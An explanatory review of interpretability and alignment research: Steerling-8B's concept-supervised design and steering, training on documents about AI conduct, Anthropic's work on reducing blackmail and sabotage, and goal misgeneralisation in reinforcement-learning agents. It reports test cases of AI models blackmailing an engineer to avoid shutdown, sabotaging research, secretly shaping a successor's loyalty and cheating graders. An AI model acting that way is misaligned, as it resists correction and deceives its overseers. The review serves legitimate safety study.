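Concept supervision is manageable for bird photographs, where 112 attributes cover much of what matters. A language model needs a far longer list, and people can't label a trillion words by hand. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, had other models do the labelling and trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, on the labelled text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the method and report that the concepts became clearer as models grew, with little loss of ability.

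### Building a library of concepts

The library, Atlas, started from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. The researchers split them into 44 million chunks, each roughly a paragraph long. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged every chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about catching rare Pokémon, for example, received tags such as "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

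The researchers grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would share a cluster. They discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral rated as incoherent, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Adding short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment brought the library to 33,732 concepts. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts. Only eight labels concern alignment, so the library is much better suited to tracking what a text is about than whether a model is behaving well.

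A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to new text and labelled 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Mistral rated a sample of these labels on a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central to the text), and the average was 2.94. The training labels were therefore usually relevant but often only loosely matched the text.

The researchers tested whether people recognise the concepts by taking 100 of them and listing the words that were unusually common in text with each label. Nine people saw only these words, tried to name the concept and rated how coherent the list was. In 55% of the ratings the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they were incoherent or noisy. Eight people then compared possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for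 names that other participants had written. Names taken from other, similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

People therefore found Mistral's names at least as good as human ones, though for a tiny sample of the library. They judged whether a name suited the labelled text, which doesn't show whether Steerling-8B uses the concept in the same sense.

### Dividing a prediction into parts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It doesn't always predict the next word, but fills in hidden words in any order within blocks of 64 tokens. For each position, its layers produce a list of numbers h, which an ordinary model would convert directly into a score for every possible word. Steerling-8B has a concept module just before this last step, which divides h into three parts:

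h = k + u + ε

The named part, k, is the sum of the directions of the 33,732 labelled concepts, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The unnamed part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains.

The score for a word is the dot product of h with that word's own list of weights, w, so it divides in the same way:

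score = k · w + u · w + ε · w

Suppose the score for "surgeon" is 5. The concept "hospital care" has strength 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 2.5 with the weights for "surgeon", so it contributes 2. Another named concept, "job titles", contributes 0.8, the unnamed concepts contribute 1.5 and the residual contributes 0.7. An overseer can see that removing the contribution of "hospital care" at this step would lower the score to 3.

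The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as h − k − u. They would do so even if the concept strengths were random, so the named part is informative only if training makes it informative.

Training therefore penalises the model for missing labelled concepts as well as for predicting the wrong words. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model has to find the concept somewhere in it. If the strengths at three hidden words are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the model's probability that the concept is present is

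1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.5) = 0.64

Further penalties push the unnamed part, the residual, to represent what the named part misses and to avoid overlapping with it. Training also switches off the residual at random so that the model relies on it less. Madsen and colleagues removed the residual entirely from a model with 1.5 billion weights and tested it on HellaSwag, which involves choosing sensible endings to passages. Its score levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model that kept the residual.

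To limit leakage, training replaces the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones before calculating the output, every time at first and about half the time later. When the researchers reduced this share to zero early in the training of a smaller model, its ability did not suffer, but the words its concepts promoted matched the concepts' names much less well. In Steerling-8B, the share fell to zero only during mid-training, and the words kept matching the concepts' names. Labels may matter most while the concepts are forming, although the two runs differed in model size and many other ways.

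### The cost of adding concepts

To measure how the method scales, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-word predictors, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. These four families had backbones (the model without its concept module) of about 9 million to 5.7 billion weights. For each compute budget, the researchers trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and looked for the size with the lowest prediction error, or loss.

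The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for the models with concepts spanned only about a 31-fold range, from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets, so the evidence at large scale comes from one model.

The researchers conclude that adding concepts imposes a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale, but their analysis instead holds fixed a change in how fast the loss falls. For each tenfold increase in compute, the fitted loss fell by 13% in ordinary next-word predictors and 15% in those with concepts. In diffusion models, it fell by 11% without concepts and 15% with them. Taken literally, these fits imply that the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

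Madsen and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. The module contains 89% of the weights in the smallest models with concepts, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. Those smallest models do badly for their size, so they have more room to improve. This supports the claim that the burden shrinks, but also makes the burden at large sizes hard to estimate from the small models.

A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close given how much larger it is than those models. But the study had no ordinary diffusion model of the same size trained on the same data, so it did not directly measure how much the concepts reduced the model's ability at eight billion weights.

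### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues found that all four measures they tracked improved with compute in both kinds of model. The table compares Steerling-8B with two predictions from the smaller diffusion models. One prediction uses only total compute, and the other uses the number of weights and the amount of training text separately.

| Measure | What it records | Better | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Steerling-8B |
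|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of word scores that comes from outside the residual | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

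Three measures were close to both predictions. Independence loss was lower than the prediction from compute but two and a half times as high as the prediction from size and text, which had fitted the small models more closely. The curves also differ in their long-run predictions for concept contribution, with one rising towards 100% and the other levelling off at about 86%.

Larger models detected concepts better and had less overlap between the named and unnamed parts, while alignment improved mainly with more training text. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't get the best result on every measure.

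The absolute value of the concept loss is a poor measure of how well a model detects concepts, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its tests. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a concept loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure. Steerling-8B scored 96.2% at detecting known concepts in new text, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

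Independence loss measures only linear overlap, so the two parts could still share information nonlinearly. It also rises when activity in both parts gets larger, even if their correlation stays the same.

For known concept alignment, Mistral rates how well a concept's name matches the words the concept promotes most. Mistral also wrote the tags and the names. The human study makes Mistral's judgement of names more credible, but people did not rate the words that Steerling-8B's own concepts promote.

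### How much passes through named concepts

The concept contribution of 0.876 counts both named and unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that people can read nearly 88% of each prediction. Madsen and colleagues do not report a share for the named concepts alone. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and after mid-training each prediction can draw on up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. Someone has to study an unnamed concept after training to understand it, as they would in an ordinary model.

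The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Its formula is

contribution = (|k · w| + |u · w|) ÷ (|k · w| + |u · w| + |ε · w|)

Suppose the named concepts add 6 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 6, and the residual adds 2. The concept contribution, computed from absolute values, is 12 ÷ 14, or 86%. But the named and unnamed concepts cancel out, so the final score of 2 equals the residual.

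Such cancellation may be rare, and Guide Labs reports some evidence against it. Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several standard tests. This suggests that most of the useful information passes through the concept module, but again it doesn't show how much comes from the named concepts and how much from the unnamed ones. Running the same tests with only the named concepts would help separate the two.

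A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training on concept labels at all, because the model could appear interpretable without the listed concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this, since each concept's contribution enters the word score. But a named concept could still carry extra information through leakage, and none of the four measures would detect it.

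The module also comes after all the model's other layers. Those layers could work out an answer in a way nobody understands before the module divides the result into concepts. If the model's next word is "guilty", the module might correctly show a large contribution from "criminal trials" without revealing what led the model to that verdict. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

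### What went wrong during training

Training Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 21 days, and several problems appeared that had not occurred in the small models. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint of training and then fell by about a quarter. In the final third of training, the overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply.

Madsen and colleagues blame the fall in knowledge on a curriculum that gradually hid more of the text, until the model typically had to fill in 80% of the words. In tests with a smaller model, this curriculum had looked slightly better than hiding a random share of the text throughout training. They attribute the overlap partly to the same curriculum and partly to the fact that training relied increasingly on the model's own concept predictions. Tests on small models alone would not have revealed either problem.

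Mid-training added 150 billion tokens with much more mathematics and code. It also went back to hiding random shares of the text, increased the pressure against using the residual, and changed the penalty for overlap. The MMLU score rose by about 17 percentage points, and independence loss fell by 19%. Madsen and colleagues credit the fall in overlap to the new penalty, not to the new mixture of text, but several things changed at once, so the cause can't be determined from these results. In the scaling models, a similar final phase that kept the same text had reduced independence loss to between a third and a tenth of its earlier value.

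The improvement did not last. The company then trained the model to follow instructions, with the concept penalties still in place.

| Stage completed | Independence loss | Concept contribution | Known concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.91 | 0.85 | 3.73 |
| Mid-training | 1.55 | 0.88 | 3.77 |
| Instruction training | 2.86 | 0.89 | 3.81 |

Overlap ended well above its level before mid-training, though the other two measures improved slightly. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in ordinary text. The names still matched the words their concepts promoted, but named and unnamed information were less cleanly separated. Fine-tuning the model without concept labels would be a harder test of whether the concepts persist.

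Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six comparable open models, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged about 58%, so Steerling-8B's score was roughly 10% lower in relative terms. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but was nearly 16 percentage points behind OLMo 2 7B. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, compared with about 45% for five of the same competitors, a relative gap of roughly 26%. The models differ in data and design as well as compute, so neither gap isolates the effect of interpretability on performance. All six competitors are also old by 2026 standards.

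### Steering with named concepts

Since every named concept has a known direction, a person can use it directly to steer the model. To test this, Madsen and colleagues had the model continue a fixed prompt while they steered the model towards each of 72 concepts from the library. Mistral rated how strongly each continuation expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

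| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering the pretrained model made it express the concepts more strongly than describing them in the prompt did, but the text was worse. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The researchers concluded that the model had not learned to respond to steering because its training had not included it.

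Mid-training therefore included four short phases in which they added a concept's direction and trained the model to activate the concept and produce words associated with it. In a separate comparison, these phases raised text quality from 0.99 to 1.14 and left general ability essentially unchanged. Even so, steering the mid-trained model worked only about as well as putting a plain description in the pretrained model's prompt, so having a labelled direction was evidently not enough to give good control.

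The exact division of the word scores also can't fully predict the effects of steering, because steering adds the direction in earlier layers, and later layers transform the result before it reaches the concept module. When the researchers suppressed the concept of academic and commercial publishing by subtracting it from the word scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by lowering the scores of only the words that the concept promotes.

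Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents suppression as a way to correct harmful behaviour. In its example, a prompt leads the model to give instructions for explosive devices, and the company finds and suppresses the responsible concepts. This is the kind of correction an overseer would want, but the company chose the example.

An independent test was much less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 medical cases and tested whether it recognised the ones that needed urgent attention. It detected 47 of 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. For each case, they then changed the strengths of the 20 concepts most closely associated with its type of hazard.

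Switching these concepts off was, surprisingly, the most successful setting. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses (20%) but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct detections (53%). Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 correct detections. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the meaning of the concepts mattered.

It is less clear that steering caused the damage. Steerling-8B detected about 36% of these hazards before steering. If its second answer to each case had been unrelated to its first, it would have corrected about 36% of the misses and spoiled about 64% of the correct detections, which is close to the result with random concepts. Basu and colleagues appear to have generated these answers with some randomness, and they list no condition in which they asked again without steering. They also chose concepts by how active they were, not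 by their names, and they mistakenly describe the whole concept library as medical, when medicine makes up about 8% of it.

Correction worked better on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. Adding a direction calculated from its activity corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled only four of 65 correct detections. Most of the errors still remained, although a linear probe could distinguish hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly. The comparison with Steerling-8B is uneven because Qwen's answers did not involve random sampling, but it doesn't support the idea that training with named concepts makes a model easier to correct.

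Steerling-8B's own steering test used concepts from the library it had trained on. *Steerable by Design* (2026) sets a stricter test for MANCELLE-3B, another model with steering built into its pretraining. The test uses 100 concepts held out of every stage of training, and the model has to express each one while answering an unrelated instruction. This is closer to how people would use such a model, because an overseer will often need a concept that nobody thought to label in advance.

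### Do ordinary models become easier to read as they grow?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that, on their measures, models become easier to understand with scale. Ordinary models might too. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues, which found that certain recurring groups of units respond to more specific things in larger models. The earlier evidence on factual relations also suggests this, since the larger OLMo model seemed to need fewer examples to represent a relation linearly. But in the comparison of six vision models, greater ability did not make a model easier for people to interpret.

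Sparse autoencoders are tools that divide a trained model's activity into simpler features. Other researchers have found that larger autoencoders recover more and finer features from a given model. Madsen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that larger models are easier to interpret.

Extrapolating from Steerling-8B to the largest models is also risky. Many leading models have used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, over 130 times as many as Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the concept module would make up less than 1% of a model at that scale, but that estimate assumes the library stays the same size. A more capable model will probably need concepts that the library lacks. Unless the library grows, more of the model's knowledge will end up in the unnamed part and the residual.

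Researchers could use the ordinary models in the same experiment to find out how much the labels contribute. The four measures all depend on the concept module, so they cannot be applied to these models. But researchers could train linear probes for the Atlas concepts on them and compare how accurately the probes detect the concepts at each size. If detection improved as quickly with size in the ordinary models as in the concept-supervised ones, greater size would explain the improvement, and the case for labelling a trillion tokens would depend on whether the labels make the concepts easier to change.

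## Documents about values and AI conduct in the training mix

Steerling-8B's library has hardly any labels for alignment, and good conduct is hard to label. Some developers instead add text to the training mix that describes how an AI system behaves or ought to behave. A language model learns what an AI assistant is from what people have written about AI, including a lot of science fiction about machines that deceive or attack people. If this learned concept of an AI assistant influences how the model acts when someone tells it that it is one, better text about AI should lead to better behaviour.

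### Training on accounts of AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers replaced documents that discussed AI or featured sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the web text, with other documents.

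Two more models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the mix. The documents included fictional news articles, research papers and film plots. They described AI systems in high-stakes situations and explained why each system chose one action over another. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. For each of 2,671 scenarios, other language models had written about 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the post-training figures, the prompt told the model to be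 helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text about AI | Before post-training, matched scenarios | Before post-training, unmatched scenarios | After post-training, matched scenarios | After post-training, unmatched scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Ordinary plus bad conduct | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Ordinary plus good conduct | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

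Adding documents about good conduct worked much better than removing discussion of AI. It also worked on scenarios that did not match the added documents, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. The advantage remained after post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

The 45% for the ordinary model is harder to interpret because choosing at random would give 50%, so the model may have had little preference either way. Adding documents about bad conduct raised the rate only to 51%. Versions that trained on such documents late provide better evidence that the documents can make a model worse. These versions chose the misaligned action 67% of the time when the documents appeared only in mid-training, and 74% when they appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

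After post-training, the model that had trained on bad conduct throughout did better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that, as in the 4chan experiment, early training on bad behaviour makes it easier to correct later. The versions trained on bad conduct only late did not benefit and still chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time. They had also trained on only about a tenth as much of this material, so either the timing or the amount could explain the difference.

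Documents about good conduct worked well even when added late. The model that received them at the very end chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after post-training, the same rate as the model that had them throughout, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. But post-training undid some of the effect. The late version chose the misaligned action only 1% of the time before post-training, but 14% of the time afterwards when the prompt said only that it was an AI assistant. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter, because their documents dealt with deception and power-seeking while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse and toxic content.

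The average score on seven standard tests of ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared late. The model that saw them throughout lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests, which account for most of its decline. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

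Other results suggest that the change in the model was fairly narrow. Before post-training, the documents about good conduct lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test, but barely affected broader traits such as agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the personality differences. The documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Two existing models of about the same size, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, chose the misaligned action only 8% and 13% of the time after their own post-training, so a low rate of misaligned choices evidently does not require these documents.

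### Documents compared with questions and answers

A developer could also teach good conduct by training the model on questions paired with good answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared this method with training on documents. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary alignment training does little to address it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

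Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 documents resembling institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. They also claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The researchers trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming and urban planning. Another model judged the answers on points such as whether they mentioned harm to animals that the question had not raised.

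| Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents started with a large advantage, but it almost vanished after a modest amount of fine-tuning on unrelated material. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that training on documents was more robust to later fine-tuning, but their figures support this only in that the model still had a small lead after 2,500 examples. It lost far more of its original score than the comparison model did.

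The initial comparison was also uneven, because training on questions and answers counted only the answers, about 0.19 million tokens, while training on documents counted all of the text, 5.12 million tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the data's form from that of its quantity.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared a model trained on documents about animals with one trained on documents about urban density. The first showed more compassion towards people, although its documents never mentioned people, and the difference persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that training strengthened a general representation of compassion. That may be right, but the model might only have learned to bring up welfare in almost any answer, which the judge would reward, since they had deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations"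 across many subjects.

Another problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote some of the documents and judged the answers. Its documents produced a score of 46.7%, compared with 37% to 38% for documents that two other models wrote from the same template. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute the difference to the quality of the data, but the judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

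It is unclear why this effect faded when the one in *Alignment Pretraining* largely survived. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* added them before that stage. However, one of their experiments began with a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced its compassion too. The amount of text seems at least as likely a reason, since even the late versions in *Alignment Pretraining* trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

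### Teaching Claude reasons as well as actions

Anthropic has applied similar methods to its Claude models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. They think that when the model had to act on its own with tools, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as its pretraining data suggested an AI in such a story would.

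The obvious remedy was to train on similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept only responses in which the AI resisted. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4 on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
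|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning added to the responses | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the responses also explained, in text visible to the user, why the action was right. The researchers generated these responses with added instructions about values such as honesty and transparency, then removed the instructions before training.

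The advice data was much less like the tests, because it consists of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Training on it still matched the best result on the tests, with about 1/28 of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, which training on scenarios like the tests had not improved. Training on such scenarios therefore has a serious drawback, since it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

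Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison supports the experiments but would be weak evidence on its own.

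The content of the advice mattered more than the advice format. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a long public document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and the company uses it throughout training. Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching its contents more directly, by training base models on synthetic documents about it and then on a small set of general conversations. A large set of these documents, combined with fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Question-and-answer versions of the same documents taught models the constitution's contents less well, though the difference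 was smaller when the questions were open-ended.

Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Few, if any, stories resembled the tests, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations. The stories described the AI character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, such as setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested retellings of old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind AI companion added. These helped much less than documents about the kinds of situation in the test. The researchers suspect that too much of each story is plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply the example of a pleasant companion to a decision about its own shutdown. Anthropic got a better result with stories, possibly because its models are more capable or because its stories explain the character's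 decisions. Kutasov and colleagues are themselves unsure which features of the stories matter.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements also lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. However, this reinforcement learning was aimed at harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of conduct as the documents. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

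### When good data makes bad data worse

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents, advice and varied reinforcement learning added up. But mixtures are not always additive, so testing each part separately can miss harmful effects. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that examples of a model cheating on graded tasks had little effect alone, but replacing four fifths of them with clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7%. The full increase appeared when the prompt repeated the instruction that had accompanied the cheating, which was to care only about passing the grader. A similar instruction that the model had not seen in training produced part of the increase, and a normal instruction produced none. The clean examples had a normal instruction, and Clarke and colleagues think this contrast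 taught the model to associate bad behaviour with the unusual one.

### Which character the model learned about

Text about AI conduct describes a character, and a model can learn about a character without acting like it. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. These models had evidently learned something about Claude's values that they did not fully apply when speaking for themselves.

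In related work on a smaller model, Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote two sets of documents about animal welfare, one claiming that AI assistants are compassionate and one that did not mention AI. The documents about AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar experiment with stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special token. Models prompted to act as that character chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. However, the researchers had also filtered discussion of AI out of those models' training data, and filtering alone reduced misaligned choices.

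An overseer might therefore need to read from the model's activity both what the model represents as good conduct and which character it represents itself as playing. A model could have an excellent concept of how Claude should behave and still blackmail someone while playing a different AI.

### Inferring concepts from behaviour

Most of these studies measure behaviour and infer the concept. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The model's concept of an AI assistant may have changed, or the model may only have learned that the cautious option is usually right in questions of this type. Kutasov and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that the concept changed, because their advice data looked so different from the tests. Models that knew more about the constitution also tended to do better on open-ended questions and to blackmail less. But the researchers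 say they do not fully understand why training on documents works better than training on conversations.

How well the new behaviour generalises is also disputed. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement for Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which include a clear case of poor generalisation. But by then Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every released model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem.

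Results are more hopeful for well-defined failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out test, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could measure their progress with existing public tests, but nobody has comparable tests for a character meant to behave well in situations its developers did not foresee.

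Behaviour may also become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and says this makes it more urgent to monitor internal activity directly.

Sam and colleagues examined their models' internal representations in the pretraining experiment described earlier. The models that most clearly separated safe from harmful text internally were usually not the ones that generated the safest text, so having a concept of harm that was easier to detect did not guarantee better conduct.

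The models from *Alignment Pretraining* are public, so researchers could run a more direct test by looking for a direction that separates aligned from misaligned actions in each model, then checking whether removing it changes the model's choices. If the direction were equally clear in all four models but removing it changed choices only in the one trained on good conduct, the documents would have taught that model to use a concept that the others already had.

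## Reinforcement learning on varied tasks

The advice and documents that Anthropic used for Claude explained why an action was right, whereas reinforcement learning provides only a score. The model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) assigns a reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. If two concepts lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the model's behaviour comes to depend on.

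More varied tasks might separate the two. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that developers now use about a million training environments and that reinforcement learning now uses more computation than pretraining. The theorem by Vafidis and colleagues gives some reason to expect that varied tasks make concepts readable, but a model can represent a concept without acting on it.

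### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the end earned the same reward as getting the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

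A success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59% of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, which greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. Larger shares reduced it further. The incentive to seek the coin was tiny at 2%, since an agent that ignores the coin loses less than 1% of the total reward if it still runs into the coin in about 55% of those levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

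A maze game required more variety. The agent, a mouse, learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged that region, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. These mazes may have done less to discourage the habit because heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese.

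In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers instead gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, even though it now needed only half of them.

Looking inside the agent doesn't necessarily reveal its goal either. The CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin didn't discernibly change them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times. An overseer who relied on the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the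 wall, although its behaviour depended on direction.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such goals. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained to find a second object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

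The agents had never had to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted one score per object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent favours evidently depends on the details of the images and the network.

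Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the second object's new feature gained less. To explain this, Brown and Young developed latent policy gradients, a method that describes an agent's goals with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them.

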